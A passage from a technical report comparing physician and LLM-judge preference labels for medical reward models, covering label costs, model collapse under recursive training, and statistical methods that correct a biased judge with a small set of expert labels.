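| Basic quality | 3,625 | 90.3% | 92.1% |
| Extra merits | 1,650 | 92.1% | 91.9% |
| Safety violations | 230 | 87.4% | 77.4% |

The reward model's 10-point lead over GPT-5 on safety amounts to 23 pairs. It had also trained on tens of thousands of examples from the process that produced the test, while GPT-5 had only a prompt. Like PrecepTron, the small judge trained on one panel's scores, the reward model had learned a particular standard. Its lead shows that it applies ProMedical's standard better than GPT-5 does, but not that it has better clinical judgment in general.

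Geng and colleagues report that licensed physicians checked every test answer against its rubric and reached a weighted kappa of 0.88, which should make the result more meaningful. However, an appendix describes GPT-4.1 as the "authoritative adjudicator for pairwise comparisons". If GPT-4.1 decided the pairs in the test, the reward model had an additional advantage, because it was trained on GPT-4.1's labels. The description of the physicians' role also suggests that they corrected existing verdicts. This could have raised their agreement, since two people who start from the same verdict will often both leave it unchanged.

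The results on individual design choices also call for caution, because Geng and colleagues report the same three scores (90.85, 92.80 and 90.26) for the reward model and for the policy trained with it, although the two perform different tasks.

One of their experiments varied the source of the labels. They relabeled the pairs in UltraMedical, the large collection with preferences from GPT-4, using rubrics from three methods, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each version. Its accuracy on UltraMedical's test set was 80.5% with the original labels and between 79.0% and 81.9% with the new ones. When the model also received each criterion separately, accuracy with ProMedical's rubrics rose to 83.6%. Giving the model the reasons behind a preference may therefore help more than replacing one set of machine preferences with another. All of these labels were synthetic, so the experiment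 doesn't compare them with physicians' labels.

### What physicians' labels cost

ClinAlign's physicians worked 632.2 hours at $24 an hour, for a total of $15,172.80, or about 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per pair. Each pair needed at least five contributions from physicians: three labels, a review of the rubric and an audit. If the reported hours include all of them, each contribution took about a minute and cost about $0.43.

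Geng and colleagues' physicians spent far longer, about 30 minutes per test case, reading the question and two answers and checking the rubric in detail. They received $4 per case, or $8 an hour. At that rate, having one physician check one pair of answers for each of the 52,000 training questions would take 26,000 hours and cost about $208,000, which explains why GPT-4.1 labeled the training data.

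At ClinAlign's hourly rate, a 30-minute judgment would cost $12, about 28 times as much as one of ClinAlign's brief contributions. Physicians' judgments would then cost 7 to 200 times the $0.06 that Lee and colleagues estimated for a machine label, and even more in countries where physicians earn more.

The tasks differ too much to show how extra time affects quality. Still, a physician with a minute to compare two long medical answers may judge partly by layout and length, as machine judges do. Haste may cause some of the disagreement in cheap expert labels, and developers could reduce that disagreement by paying for more time per label.

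### The comparison still missing

None of these four studies replaced only the physicians' preference labels with synthetic ones, keeping the same questions, answers and model, and then had a separate panel of physicians judge the resulting policies.

ClinAlign has most of the material for such a trial. Three physicians labeled each of its 7,034 pairs, and a language model could label them all for about $420 at Lee and colleagues' price. Researchers could train one reward model on the physicians' majority choices and another on the machine's labels, then use each to train a copy of the same policy. A third reward model, trained on one physician's label per pair, would show how much of any advantage of the physicians' labels came from combining three votes.

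The final evaluation would cost more than the machine labels. If three new physicians each compared the policies' answers to 500 questions, spending 30 minutes per question, they would need 750 hours in total, or $18,000 at ClinAlign's rate. The overall preference would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. Measuring a difference on emergencies with similar precision would take several hundred emergency questions.

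| Study | What differed between training runs | Physicians' or experts' role in training | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues | How GPT-4 labeled the replies, and in one run the replies too | Rules for the flowchart run | Checklist scores with 72 simulated patients, and automatic tests |
| Lyu and colleagues | How the rubrics were produced, and in one run the number of questions | Preference labels behind every rubric for the 7,034 questions, plus revisions and principles | HealthBench and other automatic tests |
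| Ye and colleagues | Which machine-made scores set the reward | None | 50 scores calculated by physicians, and larger tests with machine-made or existing answers |
| Geng and colleagues | The source of rubrics and labels, and the form of the reward | Instructions and corrections for Gemini's rubrics | A benchmark from the same process, UltraMedical and HealthBench |

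## Whether model collapse applies to preference labels

The experiments described so far used each set of synthetic labels for one round of training. But developers often train in repeated rounds, and the output of one round can become training data for the next. This raises the worry of model collapse, in which models lose variety and rare cases as they train on the output of earlier models. That worry comes from research on models that generate text and images, and whether it applies to preference labels depends on what passes from one round to the next.

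### How rare cases disappear

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare outcomes. In late collapse, its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. The main cause is that each model learns from a finite sample. Imperfect training and models too simple to represent the data add to the error.

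The simplest example is a bell curve (a normal distribution) fitted to 100 measurements. The next round draws 100 numbers from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to them, and so on. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is slightly too low, so with n samples per round,

expected variance after t rounds = σ² × (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

where σ² is the original variance. With n = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, and 100 rounds leave 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

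Correcting the estimate doesn't prevent the collapse. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 keeps the expected variance constant, but only because growth in a few runs offsets shrinkage in many. A typical run still ends with about 36% of the original variance after 100 rounds. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance eventually falls to zero even with the corrected estimate.

Rare findings can vanish in a single round. If a finding is present in 1% of cases, a sample of 100 cases has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of missing it. A model that copies the sample's frequencies then gives the finding a probability of zero, and no later round can bring it back. A sample of 1,000 would almost never miss it at first, but the finding's share would drift from round to round, and without new data it would eventually disappear 99% of the time. Language models rarely give anything a probability of exactly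 zero, so they lose rare cases less abruptly.

Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, and repeated the process for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The first model scored 34, and later models trained without any of the original data scored 20 to 28 points worse. When each round included a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

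### Keeping the original data

Because developers seldom throw away their old data, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing data with accumulating it. They trained small language models on a collection of children's stories and had each model write a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, each model predicted the test stories less well than the one before. When the new stories were added to the old ones, later models did as well as the first or better. A purely synthetic collection that grew at the same rate only slowed the decline, so the benefit depended on keeping the original stories, not just on having more data.

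Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of this result for linear regression. The error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if new data replace the old data each round, but it stays below a fixed limit if the data accumulate.

An error can do harm even if it stays below a fixed limit. In one test, a face generator trained on accumulating data preserved broad features such as gender but stopped producing details such as glasses. In medicine, a detail lost this way may be the first sign of a dangerous illness.

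GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the language experiment shows the value of a fixed starting dataset, whoever wrote it. A fixed set of labels from an LLM judge could likewise prevent further drift, but it would preserve all of that judge's errors.

### Sample size, weights and fresh data

Newer theory specifies how much data each round needs. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, treat repeated training as a random walk, in which each round adds a new random error to the earlier ones. For an estimated average, in units of the data's variance,

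squared error after T rounds = 1/n + 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/nₜ₋₁ (with t = T)

where n is the number of real samples and n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of synthetic samples. If every round uses 100 samples, the squared error after 100 rounds is 100 times what it was after the first. If each round uses twice as many samples as the one before, it never exceeds 2/n. In general, the samples have to grow faster than in proportion to the number of rounds, and faster still if the fitting method is substantially biased.

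Fresh real data help more. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, analyze training in which each round combines new real data with output from the latest model. The synthetic data are useful here because they carry information from earlier real data that may no longer be available. For an average estimated from equal amounts of both, the long-run squared error, relative to using only the new real data, is

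[w² + (1 − w)²] / [1 − (1 − w)²]

where w is the weight on the real data. Equal weights give 0.67. The best weight is about 0.62, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, and it also gives an error of 0.62. If the weight on real data falls below one third, the mixture does worse than the new real data alone.

Developers can set these weights only if they know which data are synthetic. When they don't, they can look for signs of machine authorship. In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) had models ignore words they already predicted with high confidence, since a model tends to be most confident about its own text. Models then tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before their performance collapsed. Ignoring the most predictable preference labels would be risky, because they include those for clear cases, such as whether to call an ambulance for chest pain.

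### Labeling once with a fixed judge

When a fixed judge labels a set of pairs once and a reward model is trained on those labels, the process isn't recursive, because the judge isn't trained on the result. If it labels more pairs next year, its bias toward long answers will be as large as before. The harm comes from systematic label error, which can be serious. Remedies for model collapse, such as keeping all of the judge's old labels, don't correct this error, because the old labels have the same bias.

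Preference labels also have less variety to lose than text does, because each label has only two possible values. The labels can still lose minority views if the judge always names the majority's choice instead of giving a soft label, and this loss resembles model collapse but takes only one round.

Recursion begins when the output of one round changes the judge, the answers or the medical text from which later judges learn.

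### A judge trained on its own labels

In the most direct loop, a judge labels new pairs, developers add those labels to its training data, and the retrained judge labels the next batch. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists drift from self-labeling among the errors that tend to grow over successive rounds.

*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) shows how an early mistake can become permanent. In its model, a share α of each round's labels comes from the previous version of the classifier, and the rest are correct. The labels aren't marked by source, so training selects the rule that fits the most labels.

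Suppose the first round contains no example of a rare kind of case, and the judge guesses wrong about it. From then on, each new label on such a case is wrong with probability α and right with probability 1 − α. The judge corrects itself once the right labels outnumber the wrong ones. If α is at most one half, this happens sooner or later. If α is larger, the wrong labels may stay ahead forever, and the probability of that is

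2α − 1

When 80% of labels come from the previous judge, the mistake becomes permanent 60% of the time. It would barely affect overall accuracy, because the case is rare.

Amin and colleagues also prove that better learning methods can remove such errors as long as some correct labels keep arriving. One method relies on developers knowing which label the previous judge would have given. A label that contradicts that judge must have come from the correct source, so it deserves special attention. This works less well with physicians than in the theory, because a physician may also contradict the judge by mistake or because of a legitimate difference of opinion.

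Some training loops use no outside labels at all. In the one that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it:

r(answer) = log π(answer)

The ideal update described earlier multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/τ). With τ = 1, this squares the odds between two answers in every round. The table is for a hypothetical model with only two answers to the first-seizure question, one of which recommends the scan.

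| Starting share that recommends the scan | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| 40% | 31% | 16% | 4% |

The loop makes the model more consistent without adding new medical knowledge. That consistency helps if the model's most likely answer is right and hurts if it is wrong.

An experiment with images suggests that keeping the labeler fixed limits the damage from model collapse. In *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025) trained an image generator on its own output for ten rounds. They measured image quality by FID, the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. With the original captions, FID reached 253. When a fixed captioning model wrote new captions for each round's images, it reached 223. When the captioning model also trained on the synthetic images and captions,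 it reached 313. Captions are not preference labels, but a judge that changes along with the policy can likewise adapt to the policy's mistakes.

### When the policy's answers become the next round's data

Recursion can also happen while the judge stays fixed. The policy writes several answers to each question, a reward model selects one, and developers train the policy on the selected answers. The new policy then writes the answers for the next round.

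*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes this process mathematically. With a single reward and many candidate answers, each round multiplies an answer's probability by eʳ and rescales. After t rounds, the multiplier is e^(tr), the same as after one round of ordinary training with τ = 1/t. Ten rounds therefore have the same effect as τ = 0.1 in the earlier example of the judge that favors long answers, where the trained policy almost never asked for the patient's age.

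The loop works like very strong optimization, though it doesn't create the judge's bias. Even when the reward is correct, the loop narrows the output, because answers that score slightly lower become rarer in every round.

How developers select the answers can change the outcome. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two language models on their own output for ten generations. They tracked compositionality, the use of reusable parts to build larger meanings. Without selection, it rose and then fell. Selecting texts by how well they served a task sustained it, while selecting at random did not. For medical answers, the equivalent of a task might be a clinician's check or a known diagnosis, but a biased judge's score would be a poor substitute.

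### One reward or several

Falahati and colleagues also propose a way to preserve variety without new human data. Their method picks one of several reward functions at random each time it selects an answer. If the rewards favor clearly different answers and each gets enough weight, the output settles into a stable mixture.

They tested this with an image generator trained on ten kinds of pictures. Entropy, a measure of variety with a maximum of 2.30 here, was 0.03 with one reward, 1.10 with two equally weighted rewards and 1.69 with five. But when two rewards had weights of 70% and 30%, entropy was only 0.04, so the 30% minority had almost no lasting influence.

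In a test closer to RLHF, Falahati and colleagues retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model for 30 rounds. When they selected answers for helpfulness or safety alone, the other quality declined. Alternating between the two kept both at competitive levels and preserved a more varied vocabulary. Existing models supplied both rewards, so the test did not involve clinicians' judgments.

The same mathematics applies to physicians who disagree for legitimate reasons. Suppose 60% prefer the medically stronger of two answers and 40% prefer the kinder one, each group by a margin of 2 on the reward scale. Suppose also that the policy initially produces both answers equally often.

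- One reward model trained on everyone's labels favors the stronger answer by about 0.31. After ten rounds, the policy writes it 96% of the time, and the share keeps rising.
- With a separate reward model for each group, used 60% and 40% of the time, the policy settles at 63% for the stronger answer.

With a split of 60 to 40, the minority's answer survives only if the margin exceeds ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. With a split of 90 to 10, the margin would have to exceed ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, so at a margin of 2 the minority's answer would disappear.

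Preserving variety isn't always an improvement. If the 40% are following outdated advice, separate reward models preserve their mistake. A patient who asks once also gets only one answer, and whether it is the stronger or the kinder one would be random. An answer that is both correct and kind would be better, and the policy can learn to prefer it if both reward models score it highly.

### Generated text in medical records

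A slower feedback loop runs through hospital records. An AI system drafts a report on a chest X-ray and misses a small collapsed lung. A busy clinician signs the report, and it enters the patient's record. Developers later train a model on such records, and it learns that reports on similar X-rays usually say nothing is wrong. If they then use that model to judge answers, it may prefer the reassuring one.

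He, Xiang and colleagues tested the middle part of this loop in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026). They trained models on real medical text, had them generate new text, and trained the next generation only on that output. Each generation started from the same pretrained model, so any decline came from the data. By the fourth synthetic generation, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in a sample of radiology reports.

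In another experiment, each generation of models wrote reports on real chest X-rays after training on the previous generation's reports. The share of reports that gave false reassurance about a dangerous finding rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Some of the other figures conflict. In one analysis, detection of collapsed lungs falls from 82% to 30%, but in another, the models report the condition in 95% of all images. The direction of the overall change is therefore more certain than its size.

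Two physicians also edited 100 generated discharge summaries until they were acceptable. They rewrote 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, and about 88% of the text from models that had gone through two or more rounds of training on synthetic ones. The first model was already poor, so a better one might decline more slowly.

Adding real reports helped a lot. The table shows the perplexity of fourth-generation models on real radiology reports, where the model trained only on real reports scored about 5.4.

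| Training data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 211.5 |
| Synthetic only, growing to five times as many reports | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 75% real | 6.2 |

More synthetic data clearly didn't help. He, Xiang and colleagues conclude that it can make the decline worse, but the results varied too much to establish that, with a spread of about 209 around the figure of 211.5. Real data didn't solve everything either, since the generated reports used only 43 different words with 25% real reports, compared with 62 when all the training data were synthetic. Selecting the synthetic reports closest to real ones, and the most unusual real reports, raised the count to 93.

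These experiments are deliberately extreme. In practice, hospitals keep their older records and clinicians correct some drafts. Much of the text work also used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. He, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that real contamination may be more gradual. Keeping the older records should prevent the worst of the decline, based on the findings of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, though rare details could still fade.

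The models in the text experiments also wrote reports rather than judging answers. The closest evidence about judging comes from classifiers that detect disease in X-rays. He, Xiang and colleagues trained some on 5,000 real images and others on 5,000 synthetic ones, then tested both on real images. The classifiers trained on synthetic images were 13 percentage points less likely to rank an image with a lung lesion above one without. An LLM judge trained on contaminated records might similarly become worse at recognizing rare conditions, but none of these experiments trained one.

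He, Xiang and colleagues recommend permanent tags on AI-generated text in medical records and a minimum share of human-written data in training. Tags would also let developers give human-written records more weight, which the theory of fresh data supports. But the tags would not identify a report that a clinician wrote after accepting an AI system's mistaken reading of the X-ray.

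## Correcting synthetic labels with a small set of expert labels

A few expert labels are more useful for measuring the judge's error than for adding to a large synthetic set. If the judge labels the same cases as the clinicians (the anchor set), developers can estimate its average error and correct its other labels accordingly. Developers can also fine-tune the judge on a few physicians' scores, as with PrecepTron, but its remaining errors still reach the reward model.

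### Subtracting the judge's error

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Suppose developers want to know how often clinicians would prefer a short request for missing facts to a long answer about a first seizure. The judge picks the short response in 40% of 10,000 pairs. In 200 randomly chosen anchor pairs, the judge picks it 41% of the time and clinicians pick it 70% of the time. The corrected estimate is 40% + (70% − 41%) = 69%.

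The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, because the judge's bias appears in both the 40% and the 41% and cancels out. But a poor judge makes the estimate less precise. If its labels were unrelated to the clinicians' labels, the correction would only add noise, so newer versions of the method give such a judge less weight.

Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to training in Debiased Direct Preference Optimization (DDPO). The quantity to minimize is

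L = (1/N) Σ ℓ(judge's label) − (1/n) Σ wᵢ [ℓ(judge's label) − ℓ(expert's label)]

The left sum covers the N pairs that only the judge labeled, and the right sum the n anchor pairs. ℓ is the usual penalty of −log P for a label, and wᵢ is a weight that equals 1 if the anchor answers come from the same source as the training answers. Training minimizes the penalty under the judge's labels, minus the average amount by which those labels distort the penalty on the anchor set.

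In the earlier seizure example, the penalty was 0.26 for a label favoring answer A and 1.46 for one favoring B. If the neurologist chose A and the judge chose B, the bracketed term is 1.46 − 0.26 = 1.20, which equals the score difference between the answers. Subtracting it pushes the model to widen that difference in A's favor. When the judge and the neurologist agree, the term is zero.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use almost the same correction for image generators in *DeDPO* and calculate each expert label's influence. With 200 anchor pairs in a pool of 10,000, an expert label that contradicts the judge has about 10,000 / 200 = 50 times the influence of an ordinary label, even if the physician chose carelessly.

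### Why the anchor answers must resemble the training answers

A judge's error depends on the answers it sees. If the anchor pairs contain short answers from an older model and the training pairs contain long ones, the anchor set will understate a bias toward length. Xia and colleagues correct for this with the weight

w = [p(A) / q(A)] × [p(B) / q(B)]

where p is the probability that the model behind the training answers would write a given answer, and q is the same probability for the source of the anchor answers. If A is three times as likely under the training model and B twice as likely, the pair counts six times.

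Weighting fails if the anchor set has no examples of a type of answer, because there is nothing to weight. A few very large weights can also make the correction depend on a handful of pairs. Drawing the anchor pairs at random from the training pool, as Pham and colleagues usually do, is simpler. They found little gain from weighting pairs individually. Developers who keep training the policy would need new anchor pairs as its answers change.

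### How well the correction worked

In their main experiments, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the preference labels at random to imitate an AI judge, then restored the correct labels for 20% of the pairs to serve as the anchor set. In another test, they used a real weak judge, the small model Qwen3-1.7B, and the larger Qwen3-30B in place of the human expert. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs.

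The table shows how often each policy's answers beat the starting model's answers on movie reviews and the dataset's reference answers on the other tasks.

| Task | Mixed labels, no correction | With DDPO | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, real weak judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

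DDPO closed 77% to 92% of the gap between uncorrected and fully correct labels when the errors were random flips, and about 60% when they came from the real weak judge. The real judge is the more relevant test because random flips don't reproduce a systematic bias.

Xia and colleagues did not train a DDPO comparison policy on the expert labels alone, so the results don't show how much the judge's labels added. An anchor set of 20% is also large by medical standards. For ProMedical's 52,000 training questions, that would require more than 10,000 expert labels. Language models or automatic classifiers did all the final scoring, and none of the tasks was medical.

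Xia and colleagues' theory suggests that a better judge needs fewer expert labels. The part of their error bound that depends on the anchor set grows with √(ν/n), where ν is the rate at which the judge and experts disagree and n is the number of expert labels. If disagreement fell from 40% to 10%, a quarter as many expert labels would keep that part the same.

### Correcting only part of the bias

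A correction that is right on average can still be far off in a particular training run if it uses only a few expert labels. *ABC-Align* proves that adding synthetic labels can't remove this problem. For any unbiased correction of this type, the variance of a training step (the change that a batch of labels makes to the model) is at least S/n, where n is the number of expert labels and S is the part of the variation in their effects on the model that the judge's labels don't predict.

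The method in *ABC-Align* gets below this floor by leaving some of the judge's bias in place. When synthetic labels are practically unlimited, the best weight on the expert labels is

a* = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the judge's bias, measured as the distance between the average training step from its labels and the average step from expert labels. A weight of 1 removes the whole bias, and a weight of 0 leaves all of it. With S = 1 and n = 100, S/n is 0.01, which gives these results:

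| Judge's bias B | Weight on expert labels a* | Squared error, judge uncorrected | Squared error, full correction | Squared error, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 / 0.0125 = 0.2 | 0.0025 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

For the judge with the small bias, full correction is worse than no correction, because the error in estimating the bias from 100 expert labels is larger than the bias itself. With 1,000 expert labels, the best correction weight for that judge rises from 0.2 to 0.71. Developers don't know B or S in advance, so the method adjusts the weight during training. It compares two halves of each batch of expert labels to avoid treating chance differences as bias.

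This approach is risky in medicine because B is an average over all cases. Suppose a judge has a bias of 1 on emergencies, which make up 5% of cases, and none elsewhere. Its average bias is 0.05, so with 100 expert labels the method would correct only a fifth of that average and leave most of the error on emergencies uncorrected. If developers treated emergencies separately, the weight would be 1 / (1 + 1/5) ≈ 0.83, even with only five expert labels on them.

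*ABC-Align* tested the method on reward models by training only the final scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter model on a general preference dataset of about 80,000 pairs. Expert labels covered 1% of the pairs, and 20% of the other labels were flipped at random. The reward model trained with the method ranked 77% of new pairs correctly, compared with 70% for an unbiased correction and 64% for the expert labels alone.

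Another test used labels from actual models instead of the random flips. These models' disagreements with people clustered around features such as length and formatting. Experts labeled 5% of the pairs in this test.

| Source of synthetic labels | Agreement with people | Expert labels only | All labels pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B reward model | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
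| Qwen2.5-0.5B reward model | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large reward model | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align came first in every row, but the last row casts doubt on the explanation. An untrained scoring layer has no information about people's preferences, so its labels should not have improved on the expert labels, yet they added five points. Some of the gain may therefore come from steadier training, which pulls a model fitted to few labels away from extreme scores, rather than from information in the synthetic labels. The best result also came from the second-best labeler, and the table has no margins of error.

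### The limit on what a judge can save

Developers also need expert labels to evaluate the finished policy. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied how many of these a judge can save when the goal is an unbiased estimate of a model's average score, such as the share of its answers that are correct. Even with unlimited labels from the judge,

share of expert labels saved ≤ ρ²

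where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' across the answers. They proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the model answers correctly. Such a judge can't save more than half of the expert labels.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 medical questions correctly, and the judge gives the right verdict on 90% of the correct answers and 90% of the wrong ones. It flags 90 of the 100 wrong answers but also 90 correct ones, so half of the answers it flags are correct. By the formula, ρ² is 0.39, and developers would still need about 610 expert labels to match the precision of 1,000. A judge that marked every answer as correct would also agree with the experts 90% of the time, but developers would still need all 1,000 expert labels.

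In tests with yes-or-no verdicts, using a model as a judge reduced the number of expert labels needed by less than half, except when strong models judged a much weaker one. Dorner and colleagues note that the reduction can be larger if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or if developers have enough data to train a specialized evaluator.

The same formula applies when clinicians compare two policies. If the policies are about equally good and the judge's errors favor neither, ρ equals twice the agreement rate minus 1. A judge that matches an individual physician's choices 70% of the time, about as often as ClinAlign's physicians matched each other, saves at most 16% of the labels. The limit rises to 36% at 80% agreement and 64% at 90%. It can exceed one half because a judge with 90% agreement is right far more often than either policy wins.

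The factor-of-two limit concerns a model's average score, so it does not directly apply to training a reward model, which learns many patterns at once. Its condition compares the judge's accuracy with that of the model under evaluation, and a reward model in training has no equivalent score. The proof also requires an unbiased estimate, while a reward model can rank answers correctly even if its margins are somewhat wrong. However, the variance floor in *ABC-Align* has the same form. It equals 1 − ρ² times the variance with expert labels alone, where ρ here measures how closely the judge's labels and the experts' labels change the model in the same way. Unbiased correction in training therefore also saves little if that correlation is weak, but the saving is not guaranteed to stay below half.

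### Choosing cases at random or by disagreement

Random selection is the safest way to measure the judge's average error, because every kind of case has a chance of entering the anchor set. But it is inefficient for rare cases. If 2% of questions concern emergencies, 500 random cases will include only about ten emergencies.

Many developers instead send experts the cases that are hard for machines. Liu and colleagues did something similar in Skywork-Reward-V2, looking for pairs like the ones their reward model got wrong. *VA-Judger* (2026), which presents a reward model for video with sound, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on only 60% of 200 hard pairs, so people labeled all 9,146 hard pairs.

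Disagreement between models is one sign that a case is hard. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used such disagreement to improve a codebook, a set of written instructions for sorting tutors' remarks into 30 categories. Six language models applied an early version of the codebook to 6,595 remarks. Two education experts then labeled 120 remarks on which the models disagreed and explained each choice, and another model rewrote the codebook to fit those choices. The experts each spent under three hours on this work.

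| Codebook | Models' accuracy against the experts' labels |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by a model without experts | 53.1% |
| Rewritten from experts' answers to questions (best version) | 60.5% |
| Rewritten from experts' labels and reasons | 64.9% |
| Revised by the experts over six months | 57.8% |

The machine-only revision did not help, much as in Han and Kim's experiment with disputed rubric criteria.

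The three hours understate the expert effort, because the two experts had already spent about 300 hours each on the project. He and colleagues also didn't test randomly chosen remarks, so the gain may come more from the experts' explanations than from the choice of cases. Agreement among the models didn't guarantee accuracy. For the categories with the least disagreement, the F1 score rose only from 0.66 to 0.73, out of a maximum of 1.

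### Errors that all the judges share

If every judge prefers the answer that delays the brain scan, they don't disagree, and the case never reaches a neurologist. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes on general preference pairs. For ten judges built from five open models, the average correlation between their errors was 0.21. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

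n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ̄] = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

where ρ̄ is the average correlation between errors.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At an error rate of 8%, when one judge is wrong, a given second judge is also wrong about 60% of the time (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92). If developers asked experts only about the pairs on which two such judges disagreed, they would miss about 60% of each judge's mistakes.

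Using models from different companies did not solve the problem, because their errors were about as correlated as those of models from one company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among models from the same company, but also that accurate models share more errors. A different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models and found that both tended to be wrong on the same items, so passing doubtful cases from one to the other helped little.

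When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six frontier judges, the equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the open models were right only about two-thirds of the time. Many of the extra disagreements would therefore be false alarms that take up experts' time.

Selecting anchor cases by disagreement also biases the correction. The judge's error rate is usually higher on disputed cases than overall, so applying the higher rate to every case would overcorrect. Developers can fix this by weighting each anchor case by the inverse of its chance of selection. However, cases on which all the judges agree are never selected, so weighting can't account for them, and the anchor set has to include some of them.

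### Choosing cases by clinical risk

Developers can also have experts label more of the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose a pool of 10,000 questions includes 200 emergencies, and all the judges make the same mistake on 100 of them. Selecting cases where the judges disagree would find none of these mistakes, and a random sample of 500 cases would include about five. If the experts labeled 150 of the emergencies and 350 other cases, they would find about 75.

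The average can still be unbiased if each labeled case is weighted by the number of cases it represents in the pool, which is 200/150 ≈ 1.3 for an emergency and 9,800/350 = 28 for any other case. The overall estimate is less precise than one from a random sample of the same size if errors are equally common everywhere, but the estimate for emergencies is much better. Developers could also estimate the judge's bias on emergencies separately.

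But someone has to recognize the emergencies first. If a language model sorts the questions, it may overlook the same dangers the judge does. For example, a healthy 50-year-old with normal blood tests may not look like an emergency. Simple rules written by clinicians, such as including every first seizure and every case of chest pain, would partly avoid this. A random sample of the remaining questions would show how much the rules miss.

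### Whose judgment the anchor set represents

The correction removes only the difference between the judge's labels and those of the physicians who labeled the anchor set. If those physicians were in a hurry and also favored long answers, the corrected reward would keep that preference.

Whether a judge's preference for length is an error depends on the reference labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a method that removes this preference. The method helped when the reference labels came from people who didn't share the preference. On a dataset ranked by GPT-4, which itself favors detail, the judge identified 58% of the two best answers without the method and 52% with it.

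Physicians also disagree for legitimate reasons. For example, some prefer the medically stronger of two answers, while others prefer the kinder one. Keeping every vote on an anchor pair preserves that disagreement better than recording only the majority's choice.

A small panel can still misrepresent how physicians as a whole are divided. In a pool of 10,000 pairs with 200 anchor labels, a physician who supplies 40 of them represents a fifth of the pool. If that physician cares unusually little about kindness, the correction will treat some of the judge's kinder choices as errors. More labels from the same physician would only measure that person's view more precisely, so spreading the 200 labels over many physicians is better.

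Developers also have to decide which physicians to include, because statistical correction can make a reward model follow a group's judgments more closely but can't determine which group it should follow. Neurologists may know best what a first seizure can mean, while general practitioners may know better which advice patients can follow. Physicians in another country may have different emergency numbers, drugs and waiting times for a scan.
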